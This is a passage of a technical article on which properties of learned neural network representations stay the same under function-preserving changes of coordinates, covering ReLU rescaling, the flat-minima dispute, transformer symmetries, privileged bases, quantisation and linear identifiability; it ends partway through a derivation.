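# Which properties of learned AI representations survive reparametrisation

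## Representations, changes of coordinates and what can stay the same

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list on. For any one input, the list a layer produces is a vector of activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, where a neuron is a single entry of the vector. Researchers study the rows hoping to find out what information about the input the network has encoded, for instance that two sentences mean nearly the same thing or that a statement is false.

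Researchers often study representations geometrically, by measuring the angle or distance between two representations or looking for a direction along which some property varies. These measurements depend on coordinates that the network's behaviour does not determine. An engineer can change the weights so that the internal vectors change but every output stays the same. Only some geometric properties survive such a change.

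### Rewriting a network without changing its output

Suppose a layer produces the vector h and the next layer multiplies it by the weights W, so that the rest of the network receives only Wh. Take any matrix D that has an inverse D⁻¹, a second matrix that undoes it. Adjust the earlier weights so that the layer produces Dh in place of h, and replace W by WD⁻¹. The next layer then computes

(W D⁻¹)(D h) = W h,

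which is what it computed before, so nothing later in the network can differ.

The choice of D is limited because the earlier layer has to be able to produce Dh. If h is a plain matrix product Vx, replacing V with DV produces Dh for every invertible D. But most layers also apply a nonlinear function. The common ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so multiplying by a positive number before or after ReLU gives the same result, as in ReLU(4z) = 4·ReLU(z). This is generally not true of a rotation that mixes neurons. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes the two changes that are possible. One can renumber the neurons, and one can multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its own positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same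 number. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, allow a different and richer set of changes.

A layer with two neurons, evaluated on three inputs, is enough to show the effect. Let the representations of the inputs be a = (1,0), b = (2,1) and c = (0,1), and let the next layer be a readout with weights (1,1), which adds the two numbers. We then multiply the second neuron's activation by 4, using D = diag(1,4), and divide its readout weight by 4.

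| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| c | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Readout weights | (1, 1) | (1, 1/4) |
| Outputs for a, b, c | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |
| cos(a, b) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| cos(b, c) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Distance from a to b | 1.41 | 4.12 |
| Distance from b to c | 2 | 2 |
| b = 2a + c? | yes | yes |

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the usual measure of how similar two representations are. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. By this measure, b's nearest neighbour is a before the rewrite and c afterwards. Ordinary distance gives the same reversal. The claim that "the network represents b as similar to a" therefore depends on the choice of units for the second neuron. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses a similar uneven stretch to prove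 that invertible linear maps do not in general preserve the ranking of inputs by similarity, although rotation and uniform scaling do.

The relation b = 2a + c holds in both columns, and it would hold for any other D, because D(2a + c) = 2Da + Dc. The product of readout and representation is also unchanged, by construction. An analyst can recover the old cosines by changing the rule for measuring angles along with the vectors, but must then explain where that rule comes from.

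### Three different questions

"Does this property survive a change of coordinates?" can mean at least three things, and the answers rest on different kinds of evidence.

The question can be about rewriting one fixed model, as in the example. The architecture determines which rewrites are available, and the answer follows from algebra, without any experiment. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, require a claim about what the model computes to hold under at least all of these rewrites. Otherwise, the claim would be true of one set of weights and false of another that computes the same function. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, likewise requires any statistic interpreted as a property of the model's function to have the same value under every rewrite the architecture permits.

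One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles inside that model are facts about it, even if other weights would have produced the same behaviour. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that these are facts about those weights and the procedure that produced them. They add that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the geometry recurs across random seeds and training runs. This seems right, and it limits practical work less than it may sound. An engineer who fits a detector to one frozen model can use that model's angles. The difficulty arises when someone assumes that the same angle holds in the next model, or uses it to explain what the network does.

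Whether geometry recurs is a question about separately trained models, which are not related by a given matrix D. Two training runs start from different random weights, usually learn slightly different functions, and may have layers of different widths. How much their representations share is partly a question for theory but largely one for experiment. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families. The families solve the task with different functions, and their matrices of pairwise similarities between inputs were nearly uncorrelated. The team then modified one solution by adding a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicating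 it and rescaling the copies. These changes leave the output unchanged, but they pushed the similarity matrix towards that of the other family. Geometry can therefore be nearly uncorrelated between networks with exactly the same function and very similar between networks with different functions.

Adding a neuron goes beyond a strict change of coordinates, because the new neuron can introduce numbers that the old vector did not contain. The construction is also made by hand, so it shows what is possible but not what training tends to produce. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the weights with the smallest norm removes the freedom and leaves a single geometry.

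An analyst can copy activations out of a model without changing it and rewrite them in any reversible way, for example by rescaling each column to unit variance, rotating to the directions of greatest spread, or switching to polar coordinates. This loses no information, but it may turn a straight line into a curve, or a vector with many zeros into one with none. The architecture doesn't limit the choice of coordinates, because the analyst, not the model, compensates for the change, so any limit has to come from an argument about which descriptions are reasonable.

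Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, draw the corresponding distinction for weights. A symmetry maps one point in parameter space to another point where the network computes the same function, whereas a reparametrisation, in their narrower use of the word, describes the same point in new coordinates. The two look alike because both involve an invertible map, and the flat-minima dispute described below shows what can go wrong when people confuse them.

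### Measurement scales and classes of maps

The idea that a legitimate change of description should not change a finding is much older than deep learning. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by the changes they allow. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he argued that inches and centimetres are equally good ways to record length, so a researcher should use only statistics that stay the same when the units change.

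Temperature shows how the sorting works. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second reading is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is an artefact of where Celsius puts its zero. Ratios of differences survive. The step from 10 to 30 is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18. The Kelvin scale fixes the zero and leaves only the size of the unit open, so ratios of temperatures are meaningful on it, and 20 °C is about 1.04 times 10 °C. The hardness of minerals is at the weak end. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, following Stevens's later classification, lists it as a scale of order alone. Renumbering three minerals from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 4, 9 would keep their order but change the two equal steps into steps of 3 and 5.

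For representations, the analogous sorting uses a series of classes of maps, each containing the one before it. Permutations renumber the neurons. Orthogonal maps rotate or reflect the whole space. The next class also allows scaling by one positive factor in all directions. Invertible linear maps may also shear the space or stretch some directions more than others. Smooth maps with smooth inverses may also bend it. The widest class consists of all one-to-one relabellings, which give each distinct vector a distinct new code but need not keep nearby vectors close together.

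| Class of maps | Example | What it keeps and the next class can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Swap neurons 3 and 7 | The values in a vector, apart from their order; the number of zeros |
| Orthogonal | Rotate by 30° | Lengths and distances |
| Orthogonal with uniform scale | Rotate by 30° and double | Angles, ratios of distances, nearest neighbours |
| Invertible linear | Stretch one axis fourfold | Relations such as b = 2a + c, rank, straight lines and planes, ratios of lengths along one line |
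| Smooth invertible | Bend the plane | Dimension, connectedness, holes |
| Any one-to-one relabelling | Assign arbitrary codes | Which inputs share a representation (there is no wider class) |

A property that survives every map in a class also survives every map in any narrower class, so widening the class can remove invariants but never add them. Yao and colleagues point out that if the class is too wide, little can be said about a representation, and if it is too narrow, accidents of the coordinates count as findings.

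An analyst can also combine most of these classes with shifts, which add the same vector to every representation. A shift keeps distances but changes angles measured from the origin, and it breaks the relation b = 2a + c. It preserves relations between differences, such as b − a = d − c for some fourth input d.

The temperature scales also help explain why angles fail at the fourth row of the table. Under invertible linear maps, each direction behaves like a separate Kelvin scale. Ratios along a single direction are meaningful, but different directions have no common unit, and angles can't be defined without one. In the three-point example, the rewrite changed the second neuron's unit but not the first's.

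Real layers do not always fit a row. ReLU layers allow a separate positive factor for each neuron, which goes beyond uniform scaling, but rule out most rotations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that a similarity score unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of individual features is unaffected by every invertible linear map, so no intermediate class allows rotations and separate factors but excludes some of these maps. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which expresses every invertible matrix as an orthogonal map, then a stretch along the axes, then another orthogonal map.

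People disagree about which class of maps to use when comparing networks. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued for all invertible linear maps because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. The first is that such maps affect training, since a network that learns in stretched coordinates takes different steps. The second is that the class becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. Any set of linearly independent vectors can be mapped onto any other set of the same size, so all representations of full rank count as equivalent. The small example avoids this problem only because three vectors in a plane cannot be independent. With three neurons in the layer, a, b and c might have satisfied no linear relation, leaving nothing to compare. Both objections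 are sound, but they concern training and comparison between models. For one finished model, a rewrite that the architecture allows leaves the function intact whether or not gradient descent would have found it.

### The dispute over flat minima

In machine learning, the problem first arose with network weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on its training data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks generalise well, meaning that they do well on new data, when their weights lie in a flat valley of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise it. Experiments two decades later seemed to support this proposal.

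Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, answered with the rescaling described above. In a ReLU network with weights θ₁ in the first layer and θ₂ in the second, multiplying θ₁ by a positive number α and dividing θ₂ by α changes the curvature of the loss but not the function, so performance on new data stays the same. For example, with one weight in each layer and a single training example whose input and target are both 1, the loss near the solution is ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)². The largest curvature is 2 at the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 1/10), although both give the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with non-zero curvature can be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that computes the same function. Defining flatness by the volume of the surrounding region of low loss does not solve the problem, because that volume is infinite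 for every non-trivial minimum of a network with one hidden layer. They found no similar construction against one measure, sharpness within a randomly chosen subspace.

The same paper's second argument is that a suitable change of weight coordinates can make any chosen minimum look flat or sharp. Kristiadi and colleagues fully answer this argument. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. At a minimum, the matrix of curvatures H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹, where ᵀ marks the transpose, and its determinant, a popular measure of flatness, changes. But measuring curvature requires a metric G, which defines the length of a step in weight space, and G transforms in the same way, into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. The combination G⁻¹H therefore becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same determinant, trace and eigenvalues as before. People had overlooked G because it is the identity matrix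 in the usual coordinates and so is left out of the formulas.

This does not affect the rescaling argument. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 1/10) are two points in the same space under the same metric, and their curvatures are 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave symmetries to future work. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, addresses them by treating all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and measuring flatness on the resulting quotient space, so rescaling no longer changes the result. This still requires choosing a metric on the quotient, and Miyagawa's results cover networks that fit their training data exactly under a squared-error loss. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that a meaningful measure of sharpness for transformers needs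 a quotient of this kind, because transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling.

Even a well-defined measure of flatness may fail to explain generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found some settings in which flatness provably implies generalisation and others in which some of the flattest possible models generalise badly. Rescaling cannot explain those failures, because a model that is the flattest overall is also the flattest among its rescaled versions. In some of these latter settings, algorithms that seek flat minima also failed to generalise, while in others they found models that generalised for reasons other than flatness.

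## Changes of coordinates that a transformer allows

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix gives each token a vector that starts its residual stream. Each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks to the stream. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both blocks take a normalised copy of the stream as input. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

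We can multiply by D and compensate with D⁻¹, as in the three-point example, at several places in a transformer. The operations between the two weights determine which matrices D work.

### The residual stream

Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other open-weight models use RMSNorm as their normalisation step. RMSNorm divides the stream h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Up to a constant factor, a block with input weights W therefore starts from

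W diag(g) h / ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains. Since the gains stand right next to W, an engineer can replace W by W diag(g) and set every gain to 1 without changing any output.

After absorbing the gains, the engineer can rotate the stream. Take any orthogonal map Q. Multiply the embedding vectors, and all weights and biases that write to the stream, by Q, and replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WQ⁻¹. The stream now holds Qh, and because an orthogonal map keeps lengths,

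(W Q⁻¹)(Q h) / ‖Q h‖ = W h / ‖h‖.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that the rewritten network, from embedding to unembedding, is equivalent to the original. All layers must use the same matrix Q because the residual stream is a sum, and contributions in different coordinates would not add up correctly. *ARO* (2026) calls this a coupled rotation of all the matrices that read from or write to the stream.

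A stretch does not work here, although it was harmless in the three-point example. Let D = diag(1,4) and consider the streams (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Dividing each by its length gives (1,0), (0,1) and (0.71, 0.71). Stretching first and then dividing gives (1,0), (0,1) and (0.24, 0.97). The only matrix that maps the first two vectors of the first set to those of the second is the identity, which does not map (0.71, 0.71) to (0.24, 0.97).

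To undo D after the normalisation, a matrix B must satisfy BDh = (‖Dh‖/‖h‖)h for every h. BD therefore rescales every vector, and a linear map that does this must use the same factor c for all of them. So ‖Dh‖ = c‖h‖ for all h, which means that D is an orthogonal map times a uniform scale. The same restriction appears in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), where the proof about what an attacker cannot recover starts with arbitrary invertible matrices but has to switch to orthogonal ones for models with normalisation layers.

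The uniform scale is also free, except for a small numerical effect. If everything written to the stream doubles, the division by ‖h‖ cancels the factor and the reading matrices can stay the same. But implementations add a small constant ε to the mean square before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero, so doubling the stream has the same effect as dividing ε by four. With a mean square of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this changes the normalised vector by about four parts in a million. Multiplying ε by four as well removes the difference.

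Sometimes the gains have to stay where they are, for instance when carrying a list of important coordinates from one copy of a model to another. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that the only orthogonal maps then allowed are signed permutations, which renumber coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. Any other rotation would give the diagonal matrix of gains off-diagonal entries, which RMSNorm cannot store. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer. In five public checkpoints, Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains within single layers, but no pair tied in every layer.

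LayerNorm, the older alternative used in GPT-2, first subtracts the mean of the entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), because it removes the component of h in that direction. Karasan therefore allows only orthogonal maps that leave the all-ones vector fixed. With the gains in place, Sweeney's result for LayerNorm is also narrower, allowing only permutations and a single sign flip applied to all coordinates together.

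LayerNorm's mean subtraction also allows changes other than rotations. No block receives the all-ones component, so an engineer can stretch it, or add to it any linear function of the rest of the stream, without affecting the output. Either change alters the raw cosines between representations, so the only angles that survive in a LayerNorm stream are those between mean-subtracted vectors. Ashkboos and colleagues use this freedom to convert a LayerNorm network to RMSNorm. They build the mean subtraction into the embedding and the matrices that write to the stream, so the component is zero from the start, after which every rotation is allowed.

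The algebra holds in practice. Sweeney applied random permutations, with sign flips where the architecture allows them, to seven models in 32-bit arithmetic, and no logit changed by more than 0.00013. LayerNorm does not allow independent sign flips, and applying them to GPT-2 changed the logits by as much as 105.8.

### Attention heads and low-rank adapters

An attention block consists of several heads. From the normalised stream x of each token, a head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the stream.

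Averaging is linear, so applying an invertible matrix A to every value vector also applies A to their weighted average. Replacing W_V by AW_V and W_O by W_O A⁻¹ therefore changes the value vectors but not the head's output, which depends on these matrices only through their product W_O W_V. This makes the cosine between two value vectors as arbitrary as the cosines in the three-point example. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that in grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group must also share A.

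Queries and keys behave similarly. Multiply the queries by A and the keys by the inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ, and the score stays the same, because

(A q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀ k) = qᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ k = qᵀ k.

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states this explicitly for heads with biases and adds that softmax gives the same weights when all scores rise by the same constant. Adding a fixed vector u to every key therefore leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it raises all of a query's scores by the same amount, qᵀu.

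Rotary position encoding (RoPE) removes most of the freedom to change the coordinates of queries and keys. It groups these coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair, so that scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. A change of coordinates must then preserve the score at every distance. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), each pair can still be rotated by an angle that queries and keys share, and scaled by a positive factor that multiplies the keys and divides the queries. For a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 64 × 2 = 128 free numbers out of 128² = 16,384. Adding a fixed vector to all keys is no longer allowed either, because its effect on the score would vary with position. RoPE is not applied to the values, so they can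 be changed as freely as before.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a common way to fine-tune a model by training few parameters. They leave a weight matrix frozen and add to it the product BA of two thin matrices. For any invertible G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that a single numbered component of an adapter, meaning one column of B and the matching row of A, therefore means little on its own. Depending on G, deleting one component can change the product by any amount at or above the product's smallest non-zero singular value, even though G doesn't affect the product before the deletion.

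### Hidden units of the feed-forward block

A feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. Which changes the hidden entries allow depends on σ. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, collect the allowed maps in what they call the intertwiner group of σ. It contains every invertible A for which some invertible B satisfies

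σ(A z) = B σ(z) for all z.

The second matrix then compensates for B. Without a nonlinear function, any invertible map is allowed. For ReLU, the allowed maps are combinations of the permutations and positive factors already described. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, only the permutations are allowed, because GELU(2z) is not 2·GELU(z).

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU group determines the neuron axes. Every member of the group maps the set of positive axes onto itself, and any other finite set of directions with this property can contain only those axes and their opposites. The architecture therefore makes the axes of a ReLU layer special even before training. In an experiment on a small image classifier, they transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost considerably more accuracy after a random rotation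 than after a transformation from the ReLU group.

In a second experiment, they tested how rotation affects interpretability. In the image model ResNet-50, fewer units matched a human concept after a rotation away from the neuron axes. Rotation did not reduce the number of matching units in a modified version with no activation function at the place of measurement. This fits the algebra, though the experiment covered only a few image models.

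Llama-style models use SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit is the product of two numbers, and only one of them (the gate) passes through a nonlinear function. If the gate stays fixed, an engineer can multiply the other number by any non-zero factor and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the output, apart from rounding error. The hidden units can also be reordered, provided that all three weight matrices use the same order. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) restricts the factors to powers of two when the stored model has to give identical outputs. Computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying or dividing by a power of two normally changes only the exponent and causes no rounding.

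### What survives at each place

| Part of the transformer | Allowed maps | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains absorbed | One orthogonal map for all layers; one uniform scale (up to ε) | Angles, ratios of distances, nearest neighbours |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains in place | Signed permutations; one uniform scale (up to ε) | Also the number of zeros and the relative sizes of the entries, apart from order and sign |
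| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains absorbed | Orthogonal maps that fix the all-ones direction; any rescaling of that component; one uniform scale (up to ε) | Angles and ratios of distances after subtracting the mean |
| Values in a head | Any invertible linear map | The product W_O W_V; linear relations between values |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible A on queries, A⁻ᵀ on keys; a shift of all keys | Differences between one query's scores |
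| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a positive factor for each pair of coordinates | Scores at every distance; angles within each pair |
| Low-rank adapter | Any invertible G between the two factors | The product BA |
| ReLU hidden units | Permutations; a positive factor for each unit | Which inputs activate a unit; ratios of one unit's activations |
| GELU hidden units | Permutations | All activations, apart from their order |
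| SwiGLU hidden units | Permutations; a non-zero factor for each unit | Gate values, apart from their order; ratios of one unit's activations |

Inside one transformer, the values in an attention head and the inner coordinates of an adapter are determined only up to an invertible linear map. Researchers often say this about a network's representations in general, but it is false for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. Every change of coordinates that the architecture allows in that stream preserves Euclidean angles, so the objection that cosine similarity is an accident of the coordinates doesn't apply there. The general statement can also refer to separately trained models, which is a different claim and needs different arguments.

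Whether cosines survive reparametrisation can depend on whether the vectors are recorded before or after RMSNorm applies its gains. After the gains, one can multiply the second gain by 4 and divide the matching column of every matrix applied to the result by 4. The model's outputs stay the same, but the recorded vectors are stretched by diag(1,4), which swapped the nearest neighbours in the three-point example. Anyone reporting cosines between "the hidden states of layer 20" should therefore specify on which side of the gains they measured them.

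All the rewrites in the table preserve the output for every input. More rewrites are possible if the output only has to stay the same on a particular dataset. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of this extra freedom. One is linear dependence between activations. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations on the data, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Another, with a similar effect, is linear dependence between the gradients that training passes back to a layer.

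The last source is ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs in the data. Two such neurons are both linear whenever they are on, so on the data one can replace each with a positive mixture of the two, although the ReLU row of the table rules this out in general. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect their list to be complete. If an analyst cares only about behaviour on realistic inputs, the neuron axes are therefore somewhat less fixed than the architecture suggests.

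### The privileged basis

In trained models, individual coordinates of the residual stream look different from random directions, which should not happen if any rotation of the stream gives an equivalent model. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. A coordinate system whose axes stand out in this way is called a privileged basis.

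Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once in the test data. They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold and is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the entries of a vector should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, but they fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation of the vectors.

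LayerNorm was one possible cause of the large values, since it treats the coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and does not depend on the basis. The large values persisted, and the tails of their distribution were, if anything, heavier.

Floating-point arithmetic was another possible cause, because it loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes and so might favour keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the finished model raised its loss by less than the usual difference between random seeds. Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and both performed as well as the original.

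Large coordinates seem to build up only when many layers work in the same basis. In the model with one rotation shared by all layers, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. In the model with a separate rotation for every read and write, the tails almost vanished.

The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates its path in the same way. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, and this estimate depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues named Adam as the likely cause but did not claim to have proved it.

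In a transformer with 12 million parameters trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam's separate step sizes produce a few very large coordinates in models of this kind, although the model was small and the comparison does not explain how this happens.

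Adam also works better with the standard axes than with random ones. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) had Adam compute its steps in a randomly rotated parameter space. This slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%. However, GPT-2 trained faster with rotations computed from the singular value decomposition of the gradients than with the standard axes.

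*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that training with Adam depends on the basis used inside attention. Singh initialised transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each head. They continued to compute the same function under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% of their size. Adam keeps such models equivalent only when they differ by a signed permutation, which is also the kind of map that RMSNorm's gains allow.

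Singh also proves that some newer optimisers, including Muon, respect rotations of this kind. Models trained with Muon might therefore have weaker outliers, but his experiments concern products such as W_QᵀW_K and do not settle this.

A coordinate can thus be arbitrary for the function and still carry a mark from training. "Coordinate 17 has unusually large values" may reveal something about the optimiser but not about what the network computes, because a rotated copy with the same outputs has no such coordinate. The neuron axes of a ReLU layer are in a stronger position, since no rewrite that holds for all inputs can rotate them away. (Guda, in a 2026 post, uses "privileged" differently, for geometry relative to the unembedding vector of the predicted token. That vector rotates together with the stream.)

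### Rotation and rescaling in deployed models

Engineers routinely use these symmetries to make models smaller. Quantisation stores numbers with few bits, often four, and numbers that share a scale all lose precision when one of them is very large. A random rotation spreads a single value of 20 over 1,280 coordinates, typically contributing about 0.56 to each. *QuaRot* (2024) absorbs the gains as described above, rotates the model to spread out large values, and then runs it in 4-bit arithmetic. SpinQuant, another quantisation tool, learns its rotations.

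*GaugeQuant* also learns rotations, including one for each set of values in the attention heads. It does not rotate queries and keys because RoPE permits too few rotations to be useful. It notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the feed-forward block's hidden units, so some of the computation has to happen while the model runs.

SliceGPT rotates the stream to line up its axes with the directions of greatest variance, then deletes the directions with the least. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, and the model kept 99% of its performance on test tasks without further training. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress, and *La RoSA* (2025) uses a rotation per layer to let the model skip more of its activations. Kim mentions methods that rescale instead of rotating, either by equalising the ranges of weights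 in adjacent layers or by shifting scale from activations into weights.

In all these cases the change of coordinates is exact, but the later rounding or deletion is approximate. The exact step alone saves very little storage. Koike-Akino searched for the equivalent weights that compress best and saved about 14 kilobytes on a checkpoint of roughly 200 megabytes.

The copy of a model that a company runs may therefore use different coordinates from the copy that a researcher studied. A direction found in one copy still works in the other if it undergoes the same change of coordinates as the model. Sweeney applied a signed permutation to the residual stream of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and to its steering vectors. The vectors' effects on the output changed by no more than 0.00003, although the lists of their ten largest coordinates before and after the permutation had almost nothing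 in common.

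## What separately trained models are bound to share

The rewrites described so far apply within one model, but we can use models' outputs to work out what separately trained models have in common. If two language models give every next token the same probability in every context, and a mild condition on their tokens holds, their final representations agree up to an invertible linear map, however differently the two networks compute them. The final representation is the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies to produce the logits.

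### Equal outputs and the final representation

The theorem applies to models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. In a language model, x is the preceding text, f(x) its final representation, y a possible next token, and g(y) that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the theorem and show that the family also includes image classifiers and the text-filling model BERT.

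The proof is short. Dividing the probability of a token y by that of a reference token y₀ cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The output probabilities therefore fix the inner product of f(x) with every difference between token vectors. Let f(x) have m entries. Choose m tokens besides y₀ and write their differences from y₀ as the columns of a matrix L. A second model with the same probabilities has its own f′ and L′, and they satisfy

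L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).

If L and L′ are invertible, then f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A does not depend on x, so the same linear map takes f(x) to f′(x) for every input.

The assumption that such tokens exist is called the diversity condition. It requires at least m + 1 labels whose vectors differ from one another in every direction of the representation space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 meets it easily, since it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 dimensions in its last layer cannot meet it.

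The theorem does not determine the angles between context vectors, as an example of two models with the same three tokens shows. The token vectors are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in the first model and (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) in the second. The first model represents two contexts as (1,0) and (0,1), and the second represents them as (1,−1) and (0,1). In both models, the second and third tokens have log-probabilities of 1 and 0 relative to the first token in one context, and 0 and 1 in the other. The models therefore make identical predictions, but the angle between the two context vectors is 90° in the first model and 135° in the second.

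Two training runs never produce exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close to linear the relation between the models' representations is. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the representations correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two representations. In a simulation with two-dimensional representations and 18 classes, the mean correlation rose to 1 during training, up to estimation noise. In small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it increased with the amount of training data and the width of the hidden layers.

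They also compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers correlated more strongly across models than three earlier layers did, which fits the theorem. But this is a loose test, because the four models have different widths and do not share an output distribution.

### What a final RMSNorm adds

The theorem allows any invertible linear map because it assumes nothing about the lengths of the vectors. Many current language models end with an RMSNorm, which gives all final states the same length before it applies the gains. This shared length should restrict the map much further. The derivation below starts from the theorem and assumes exactly equal outputs.

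Group the gains with the token vectors, so that f(x) is the normalised state before the gains. Its length is √m for every input, if we ignore the small constant ε. Two models with the same width and outputs then satisfy ‖A f(x)‖ = ‖f(x)‖, or equivalently

f(x)ᵀ (AᵀA − I) f(x) = 0

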